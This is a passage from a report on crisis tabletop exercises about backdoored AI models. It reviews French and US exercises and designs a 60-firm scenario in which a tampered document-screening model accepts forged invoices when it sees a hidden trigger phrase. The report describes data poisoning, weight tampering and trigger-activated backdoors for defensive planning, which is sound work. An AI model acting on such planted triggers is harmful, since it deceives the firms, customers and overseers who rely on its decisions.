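The last inject explained both attacks. The poisoned data had trained Alfred to respond to a particular sequence of text, which attackers then hid in phishing emails. It had also trained the video model to respond to the symbol, which people hired by the state attacker held up in front of the cameras. The airport had authorized the system to order an evacuation on its own analysis, without staff confirming the alarm.

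### How well the design works

The airport, Northgate, correctly denied using Alfred and concluded that NeuralForge's problem did not affect it. But its own model came from the same supplier and was trained on the same poisoned dataset. Elm Insurance could make the same mistake if it searched its list of suppliers for the screening model's name, found nothing, and assumed it was unaffected.

An alert player could have caught the airport's mistake, because NeuralForge had said 25 minutes earlier that it was checking its other products. The script does little to encourage this: its guiding question after the denial is about privacy, bias and over-reliance on automated systems, and nothing in the facilitators' notes prompts them to ask whether the airport had checked what its own model was built from.

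The script covers about 123 hours of story in two hours of play, or roughly an hour a minute. The airport's part moved even faster in practice, with only 25 minutes between the first false alarms and NeuralForge's full explanation. The players had little time to form a theory or find out that it was wrong.

One guiding question also revealed too early that the models had been attacked. At 4:15 pm the players knew only that the cameras were raising too many false alarms, which could have come from a faulty camera, an ordinary defect or a recent update. The script then had them discuss how their monitoring would adapt to "a confirmed attack" on their models. Fifteen minutes later, an inject revealed the trigger as well.

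The final inject gave players both the cause and the scope of the compromise, and they had no reason to doubt it. In a real incident they might, because an intruder had been inside NeuralForge's network and the company could easily have misjudged the extent of the damage. SolarWinds, for example, had to move the start of its own compromise to an earlier date. NeuralForge's explanation also omits facts that customers would need, such as when the video model was poisoned and which versions were affected. The airport is the only user of that model in the story, so players never had to trace an unknown number of customers, which is the hardest part of scoping a shared model.

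The materials are inconsistent about Alfred. According to the briefing, researchers found an ordinary vulnerability in it and opportunistic criminals exploited it, while the state attacker worked separately on the video model. But the last inject attributes both problems to poisoned data. If the state attacker also planted Alfred's trigger, the criminals must have learned it somehow, perhaps from the researchers' findings. A facilitator who had read only the briefing might have struggled to explain this.

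Most of these faults matter less for ANSSI's stated aims, which were to spread good practice, bring the two professions together and explore how organisations could share information. A fixed script that supplied the answers kept all the rooms at the same point in the story, so everyone could discuss the same problem. ANSSI encourages organisations to use the materials, and the faults matter more for a firm that uses them to test itself. A bank that ran the script unchanged would learn little about whether its staff could diagnose a compromised model, because the script gives them the diagnosis.

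### What the participants said

The main published result is ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*, a summary of the participants' discussions. Several of its points apply directly to a shared model.

Participants thought the usual way of fixing software often would not work for models, because a corrected model might disrupt the changes customers had made to their own copies, especially fine-tunes. They suggested a supplier could publish stronger filters, temporarily replace the underlying model with a corrected one if it had one, or send out small adjustments to the weights with instructions for applying them. Cedar Insurance's supplier could not simply apply such an adjustment, because its fine-tune has different weights from those the adjustment was made for.

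The participants also noted that it is hard to identify exactly which word, phrase or other input triggers a flaw, and that this makes it harder to warn customers and repair the model. In the exercise, they received the trigger symbol within five minutes of the evacuation, so this point must have come from their own knowledge of such systems rather than from trying to find the trigger.

The players doubted that ordinary investigative methods would be enough to analyse past data from systems whose workings are hard to inspect. They recommended examining the model's logs, inputs and outputs, and auditing the model itself where tools exist. The lessons report adds that developers need to plan for these records when they design a system. The script raises the question of past data at 3:10 pm, during the theft from NovaTrade, and does not return to it after the poisoned video model is discovered.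 The players therefore did not have to consider which of the airport's earlier alarms had been false for the same reason, or whether the symbol could also have hidden a real threat.

Participants favoured disconnecting a suspect machine from the internet in the first hours of an incident, but leaving it switched on to preserve evidence. They also wanted investigators to establish early whether the cause was an attack or a malfunction, which they thought were often harder to tell apart with AI. They said public alerts should be written so that data scientists can use them, since the people who maintain a model may not be security specialists.

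The lessons report also recommends limiting automatic decisions in critical settings and preparing manual procedures for when an AI system is unavailable. Both would have helped Northgate. If a guard had needed to check the camera before anyone ordered an evacuation, the symbol would have caused little more than a false alarm. But a guard who had already dealt with dozens of false alarms that day might dismiss a real one, and in the script the false alarms were straining the team.

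The summary contradicts itself about crisis plans. It first reports that existing plans need a significant overhaul and that AI demands a fundamentally new approach, but later in the same answer it concludes that firms should add AI to their plans without completely rethinking them. Perhaps different rooms reached different conclusions and an editor combined them. The lessons report takes the second view and says that existing crisis arrangements fully apply to AI.

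The summary does not name the speakers or give the number of people who held either view. ANSSI states that the recommendations do not commit the participants or the organisers. They are best read as suggestions from people who know the field. Neither document reports a score, a time to diagnosis or a comparison between rooms.

### CISA's two exercises of 2024

CISA held its first AI exercise on 13 June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. The four-hour exercise involved more than 50 AI experts. CISA's press release lists 13 companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, and several government bodies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency. HiddenLayer and Protect AI, which later found or counted malicious files on Hugging Face, also took part.

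The press release describes the scenario only as a cybersecurity incident involving an "AI-enabled system". It quotes an executive from the security company Palo Alto Networks, who calls the incident "the compromise of a critical AI system". That could equally mean altered weights or an ordinary intrusion into the computers around a model. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that CISA was keeping the details private, as organisers of tabletop exercises usually do. CISA has since posted a scenario for the first exercise on its website.

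Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told Axios that the exercise had helped the agency work out whom to call at each company when an AI incident happens, and had helped the companies do the same. This is the clearest result. It is modest but useful, because a warning about a shared model does little good unless it reaches someone who can act on it. Another participant told Axios that the discussion had identified possible new threats, but did not say which.

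The second exercise took place later that year at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and testing for AI models. Scale AI said more than 90 experts attended, including some from the financial sector, so the exercise included firms that use AI in critical infrastructure as well as companies that build it. Participants tested a draft of the playbook that CISA published in January 2025.

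Scale AI's post does not describe the scenario or report any findings. As of September 2025, CISA's exercise page had no scenario for the second exercise and no results from either. One listed aim was to find weaknesses in how government and industry respond to AI incidents, but the page does not list the weaknesses that participants found. Outsiders also cannot see what changed in the playbook because of the test.

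CISA does publish results from some exercises, such as the full after-action report *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), which covers a different cyber exercise. A similar report on the AI exercises could have shown other organisers where participants disagreed or lacked information, without revealing which company had struggled.

### Later exercises in finance and other sectors

The most senior of the later financial exercises ended on 18 May 2026. It simulated a large cyberattack across all the G7 countries and involved finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities, according to the G7 Cyber Expert Group's press release, *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026). The press release does not mention a compromised AI model. The exercise tested whether authorities could coordinate and communicate with one another, so even if the scenario had included a poisoned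 model, it would have revealed little about whether a bank could find one.

Denmark's 2026 stress test comes closer in substance. Denmark's financial supervisor and central bank worked with 11 of the country's largest financial-sector organisations on a scenario in which corrupted data made it unclear who owned which securities. GRC Report's *Danish Cyber Stress Test Spurs New Financial Sector Resilience Measures* describes how participants suspended trading and settlement and carried out a long clean-up before customers could trade normally. The Bank of England's 2022 exercise also involved corrupted data.

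The Danish disruption was easier to recognise than a dormant backdoor, because trading stopped. Firms can also check their ownership records against each other's, but they cannot check a screening decision this way. The authorities developed the scenario with the participating firms, which probably made it more realistic, but anyone who helped write it and then took part would already have known what was wrong.

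The Danish test confirmed that no participant could manage such a disruption alone, and the firms and authorities agreed to write a shared playbook for the securities market. Users of a shared AI model would face the same difficulty, and they might not know who the other users were.

AI has appeared in other exercises as something attackers use. FS-ISAC (2024), an information-sharing body for financial firms, advertised a half-day exercise that October about deepfakes and trading algorithms that undermine confidence in the financial system. The ESRB's July 2026 paper on AI with cyber capabilities includes three hypothetical narratives, ranging from a localised incident to system-wide disruption, which are meant to aid discussion and have no assigned likelihood. They concern AI that helps intruders break in, so a bank could use them without considering whether its own models were trustworthy.

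Large exercises outside finance have used more familiar attacks. In a 2026 EU exercise on rail networks and ports with more than 5,000 participants, ransomware paralysed ticketing and other services, and the attackers leaked passengers' data (Agence Europe's *EU tests cybersecurity reserve in joint exercise simulating cyberattacks on rail networks*).

A firm that wants to learn from another firm's exercise with a poisoned model has little to work from beyond the French materials. Some bank may well have rehearsed this scenario in private, since many firms run exercises that they never announce. A short public summary can also leave out part of a scenario.

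### What discussion can show about readiness

ANSSI's guidance for organisers describes a crisis simulation as an exercise in which observers evaluate how players react, organise and coordinate. Such a simulation can test a crisis team and its continuity measures, and show how people cope with stress. The scenarios in the guidance last two to two and a half hours, about as long as the summit exercise, so ANSSI would have had time to evaluate the summit players if it had wanted to.

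Discussion is good at exposing confusion about responsibilities. If Alder Bank's head of lending and head of security each believe the other can switch off the screening model, ten minutes of conversation will reveal it. Discussion can also reveal that nobody has a phone number for the model's provider, or that the lawyers expect to approve a public warning that the engineers plan to send immediately. A firm can fix such problems the following week.

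A tabletop exercise is weak evidence of what a firm can actually do. Someone from Alder might say that the bank would search its old documents for the trigger phrase, and everyone might agree, but nobody would discover that the bank had deleted the oldest ones unless someone checked. Discussion alone also wouldn't show whether a substitute model had been connected, or whether a vendor would answer within an hour as promised. The Danish authorities followed their tabletop with a real-time simulation, which puts more pressure on people to act. But a simulation would reveal the missing documents only if it used the firm's real archive.

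Exercise participants may also be unusually well prepared. ANSSI and CISA invited specialists who knew in advance that the exercise was about AI. The investigator at Cedar who first saw the forged invoices would not have known that AI was involved, and would probably have suspected a dishonest customer or a careless colleague long before suspecting the model.

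## Designing an exercise with delayed activation and uncertain scope

Published guides to cyber exercises do not cover a model that carried a backdoor for more than a year before anyone noticed. NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (2006) divides the work into design, development, conduct and evaluation, but deals only with exercises inside one organisation. *The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology* (Zacharis, Sarri and colleagues, 2026) is for planners of national and sector-wide exercises, which suits a shared model better. DHS's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Volume V* (2005), a manual on preventing terrorism, is also useful because players in its exercises have to piece together small signs of a plot, much as fraud investigators would with a backdoor.

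A procedure for this scenario could have seven steps:

1. Choose the compromise vector.
2. Write a hidden record of what really happened.
3. Date the implant, the first activation and the discovery.
4. Decide what evidence each firm could obtain and how reliable it is.
5. Write the injects.
6. Set the decision points.
7. Score the result.

The guides cover the hidden record, the injects and the debrief. The treatment of evidence, the example of 60 firms and the scoring measures are a new synthesis that no exercise has tested.

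### The hidden record

DHS calls the hidden record the "Ground Truth". It contains the details that must stay the same throughout the exercise, including the timeline and the attacker's profile. One member of the control team checks every unscripted inject against it. This check is important here because players will ask questions that nobody scripted, and if two controllers gave different answers about Birch Bank's copy of the model, they would accidentally create a false clue.

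Players should never see the record. CISA's *Controller and Evaluator (C/E) Handbook* restricts scenario details to the people running and assessing the exercise. Anyone who helps write the scenario cannot play in it, so a firm that wants to test its head of fraud should not send that person to the planning meetings.

The example exercise involves 60 banks and insurers and the document-screening model. In the scenario, an intruder at the developer altered the weights before publication. From the stress profile for this vector, the control team already knows that customers' hash checks will pass and that an earlier version is safe only if it predates the intrusion. The intruder planted the backdoor in January 2026, the first forgery got through that November, and Cedar Insurance noticed the pattern on 6 April 2027.

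Of the 60 firms, 24 use the altered model:

- Nine know that they use it. Four, including Alder Bank, use the hosted service, three, including Birch, run a downloaded copy, and Cedar and one other insurer use the fine-tune.
- Fifteen have it through vendors without knowing. Fern supplies eight of them, including Elm Insurance, Gorse supplies five and Hazel supplies two.

The trigger has fired at Cedar, Alder and Elm. The other 36 firms don't have the model, but seven of them buy Ivy's software, which contains an unrelated model with a similar name.

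Ten firms might send real teams, and a group from an industry body might keep a shared list of exposed firms. At least one real vendor should also take part, because Zacharis and colleagues warn that leaving out key vendors gives firms false confidence. The control team would play everyone else, including the developer.

### What each firm can find out

Next, the control team decides what players will learn if they check the right source of evidence. A source can be inaccurate, but the control team should know when and why.

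| Evidence | Who can get it | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's own inventory | All 60 firms | Right for 45 firms, wrong for the 15 that have the model through vendors |
| A scan of model files | The 20 firms that hold a model's files | Flags three of the five altered copies and two of the 15 unrelated models |
| Test documents containing the phrase | Any firm that knows the phrase | Right, if the firm uses several documents |
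| Vendors' answers | Each vendor's customers | Fern is right, Gorse is wrong at first, Hazel is late, and Ivy is right but answers only if asked |
| The developer's account | Everyone | Wrong at first about which versions are safe |
| Old documents | Each firm | Complete at 20 of the 24 firms; four have deleted some |

The control team should decide the scan results before the exercise starts. If a controller invented them during play, the results might become closer to the truth than a real scanner's would be, and players could learn to take cues from the controller instead of the evidence. Rerunning the same scan on the same file should also give the same result. Otherwise players could scan Birch's copy ten times and take the majority result, which would not work with a real scanner that has a blind spot.

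### Ways to represent delay

The example has two delays. The backdoor goes unnoticed for almost 15 months, and then the firms need about a month to trace it.

A briefing is the easiest way to cover the first delay. Zacharis and colleagues recommend giving players a "state of the world", an account of the days or weeks before play begins, which might mention a system that has been behaving oddly. Everyone then starts with the same facts. But if the briefing mentions that Cedar closed a complaint about a strange invoice in December, players will know that the complaint matters. The control team can hide the complaint among ordinary events, such as a software update and a change of auditor.

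The control team can add a few forged invoices to a copy of several thousand old documents and have the players find them. This takes much more preparation than a briefing, but it shows whether a firm can search its archive at all. The search might also turn up a real forgery. Kick (2014) says in the *Cyber Exercise Playbook*, a guide from the US research organisation MITRE, that the people playing the attacker should confirm or deny within 30 minutes that a suspicious activity is theirs. The same rule would work for suspicious invoices.

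For the second delay, the control team can move the story forward between rounds. Federal Times describes a cyber exercise that jumped three weeks in this way. In Missouri SEMA's *Situation Manual* (2020), a template for emergency exercises, each stage opens with an update on the period it covers. Jumps let an exercise cover a month in a day, but players don't experience the wait for a vendor to answer an email. Before each jump, the control team should ask which systems will keep running during the skipped time and apply the consequences. If Alder leaves its screening model on for a week, more forgeries should get through.

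Separate sessions held weeks apart are slower and more realistic. Between sessions, firms can write to their real vendors and check their real logs to verify claims made in the first session. The drawbacks are that people drop out and players from different firms may compare notes.

A combination would suit the example. Players get the planted records a week beforehand, play days 1 and 3 in the morning and day 10 in the afternoon, and return almost three weeks later for day 30, so the last gap lasts about as long in real life as in the story.

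### Ways to represent uncertain scope

An incomplete inventory is the easiest source of uncertainty to arrange, because most firms already have one. Players can bring their real lists of software and vendors, and the control team can add the fictional model to some of the products. A firm that has recorded which models its vendors use will find out sooner whether it is affected, and the exercise should preserve that advantage.

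Conflicting test results show whether players understand how much they can learn from a test. For example, a scanner might raise five alarms in 20 scans, two of them false, and miss two altered copies. Players can't judge how much to trust the scanner unless they know roughly how often it is wrong.

The exercise can use late vendor replies to test customers' contracts. The vendor Hazel might answer on day 30 by default but on day 8 to a customer whose real vendor contracts require a prompt answer about security incidents. Preparation would then affect the outcome, which it would not if every vendor replied on a fixed date.

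Designers should be most sparing with false leads. Players should be able to disprove each one with evidence available to them, as Ivy's customers can by asking Ivy or testing its product. Zacharis and colleagues warn that too much information confuses players and distracts them from the purpose of the exercise. One or two false leads are probably enough for a day.

### The example on days 1, 3, 10 and 30

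The table shows what players learn if they ask for nothing. Players who investigate can learn much of it earlier.

| Day | What players know | What they don't know | Choices they face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (6 April) | Several forged invoices that Cedar's model accepted share a phrase. Nine firms say they use the model and 51 say they don't. | Fifteen of the 51 are wrong. The phrase might just be one forger's habit. | Should Cedar stop the model, restrict it or wait? Whom should it tell? |
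| 3 (8 April) | Tests show that the phrase controls Cedar's fine-tune. Cedar's supplier suspects its own training examples. Scans of 20 models raise five alarms. | The original model has the same backdoor. | Are two firms affected, or at least nine? Who should get the phrase? |
| 10 (15 April) | The phrase also works on the original model. Fern confirms that its eight customers have it. Gorse denies using it and Hazel hasn't replied. A news report blames Ivy. Alder and Elm have found forgeries. The developer believes its March 2026 version is safe. | Gorse is wrong, the news report is wrong, and so is the developer. | Should Gorse's customers accept the denial? Should Ivy's stop? Can anyone return to the March version? |
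| 30 (5 May) | Gorse corrects itself and Hazel confirms that it uses the model. Ivy proves that its model is unrelated. The developer dates the tampering to January 2026. | Whether there were forgeries among the deleted documents. | Which services can restart? How far back should each firm review? |

The list of firms known to be exposed therefore grows from 9 on day 1 to 17 on day 10 and 24 on day 30. By day 30, players know that the trigger fired at three firms, but they should report "at least three" because four firms cannot search all their old documents.

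Zacharis and colleagues advise against decisions that are obvious or have only two answers. On day 3, Cedar has to decide how widely to share the phrase, and several answers are reasonable. If Cedar shares it with the eight other known users, they can confirm that the original model is altered, but nobody will find the vendors' customers. If all 60 firms get it, they can each run test documents through their own software and complete the list by day 5. If each firm has a 1% chance of leaking the phrase in a week, the chance of a leak is about 9% with nine firms and 45% with 60. The control team can draw a random number to decide whether the phrase leaks. If it does, new forgeries arrive at every firm still running the model.

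Players should agree beforehand on what evidence would make them stop using the model. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced a crisis caused by criminals using an AI model. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the model's risks. In the 60-firm example, the developer's mistake about the March version tests whether firms rely on the developer in the same way. A firm that ran the forged invoices through that version on day 10 would discover the mistake at once, while one that trusted the developer could use an altered model for another 20 days.

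Each inject needs a time, a recipient and an expected reaction. For example, Gorse emails its five customers on the morning of day 10 to say that its product does not contain the model. The expected reaction is that somebody asks what Gorse checked, or tests the product. Kick suggests that controllers send a written notice, or even coach the players, when they miss something the exercise depends on. That is good for training, but in a scored exercise the observers should record the help and give the players no credit for that discovery.

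The control team should also rehearse the whole script. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise scenario that its designers ran seven times between February and June 1995. They started with their own colleagues and kept revising it as they worked up to senior officials and company executives.

### Scoring without rewarding guesses

Scoring players only on how many affected firms they find would reward declaring every firm affected on the first day. The score must therefore also penalize stopping firms that don't have the model. One way is to count firm-days, so that one firm wrongly stopped or wrongly left running for ten days counts as much as ten such firms for one day.

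The table compares four invented teams over the 29 days from day 1 to day 30. It assumes that firms stop the model when the team lists them as exposed, and not before.

| What the team does | Affected firms left running (firm-days) | Unaffected firms stopped (firm-days) | Correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists all 60 firms on day 1 | 0 | 1,044 | Day 30 |
| Waits for proof: lists two firms on day 3, 17 on day 10 and 24 on day 30 | 342 | 0 | Day 30 |
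| Lists the nine known users on day 1, then acts on every alarm, confirmation and news report | 275 | 194 | Day 30 |
| Lists the nine known users on day 1 and gives all 60 firms the phrase on day 3 | 60 | 0 | Day 5 |

The team that shares the phrase does best, but observers should report the risk of a leak alongside the table, which leaves it out. Adding the two columns of firm-days would be a mistake, because a week without screening might do little harm to one firm but stop another from paying claims. The participants should therefore decide how much each kind of error matters.

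DHS compares the path planners expected with the one players took. In this exercise, the control team can work out that a team using all the available evidence could have a correct list by day 5 at the earliest. A team that finishes on day 12 is therefore seven days behind what was possible. Without the day 5 baseline, evaluators could learn little from the finishing day about how well the team did.

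Asking for probabilities also discourages bluffing. On day 1, players could give each of the 60 firms a percentage chance of having the model. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is the average squared difference between each stated chance and the truth (1 if the firm has the model and 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A team that relies on the firms' inventories and is certain that only the nine known users have the model scores 0.25. If it gave the other 51 firms a 30% chance each, it would score 0.18. Giving all 60 firms a 40% chance scores 0.24, which is still slightly better than the confident answer.

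The remaining measure is whether players change their decisions for good reasons. Before the exercise, the control team marks the injects that should lead to a change. In the example, these four are the discovery that the phrase works on the original model, Gorse's correction, Ivy's proof and the January date. The control team also marks two injects, a scanner alarm and the news report about Ivy, that should prompt questions but not a stop on their own. A team that changes course after every inject would get the first four right and the other two wrong. At each decision, players write down their reasons and what would change their minds, so observers can tell a lucky guess from sound judgement.

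Zacharis and colleagues recommend choosing such measures before play so that observers know what to record. In its template, Missouri SEMA promises players an open, no-fault setting. Scoring is compatible with that promise if the results describe the group's decisions rather than those of individuals.

### Will players find a backdoor because they expect one?

Players who join an exercise called "The Poisoned Model" will suspect the model within minutes, so the exercise is a poor test of how a claims department would react during normal work.

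A neutral invitation helps, and the organisers could truthfully describe the subject as "a problem with document processing". They could also run the exercise in several rooms and make the cause an ordinary defect in half of them, so that always blaming a backdoor would be wrong in half the rooms. On day 1, players in every room see the same forged invoices with the same phrase. On day 3, the phrase controls the model's answers in half the rooms. In the other half, it has no effect, and the model turns out to be bad at reading faint scans.

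Neither measure fully removes the problem, because people in an exercise expect something to go wrong. The exercise therefore can't show how long a firm would take to notice a backdoor during normal work. To find out, a firm could put harmless test forgeries into its daily documents without warning the reviewers. The scores above are less affected, because the clock starts after Cedar has noticed the forgeries, and suspecting the model on day 1 doesn't reveal that Gorse's product contains it.

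### Does an undetectable attack teach anything?

Another objection is that an exercise is pointless if no test could have found the backdoor, because players can't practise detecting it and may leave believing that nothing they do matters.

The objection would hold for an exercise in which every search failed. In the example, however, Cedar notices forged invoices, so nobody has to find the backdoor by examining the weights. The outcome then depends on ordinary preparation: whether firms know what their vendors supply, who can switch the model off, and whether old documents still exist. The same preparation would also help with a defective model or a vendor that suddenly went out of business.

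The control team could keep the trigger phrase hidden until the end of the exercise. Players would have to limit the damage without knowing it, for instance by having staff check the largest payments. Observers could still score how much money the forgers got and how many honest customers had to wait.

Players learn what they missed in the debrief. Kick recommends revealing the attacker's actions and comparing the players' responses with the expected ones. RAND went further in its "Day After" exercises. After players had worked through a crisis and its aftermath, RAND took them back to the day before the crisis and asked what they could have done to avert it. For the 60 firms, that day could be in October 2026, when the backdoor was already in place but nobody had used it. Elm could have asked Fern which model was in its claims software and required a person to approve large claims, though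 it could not have found the backdoor by testing the model.
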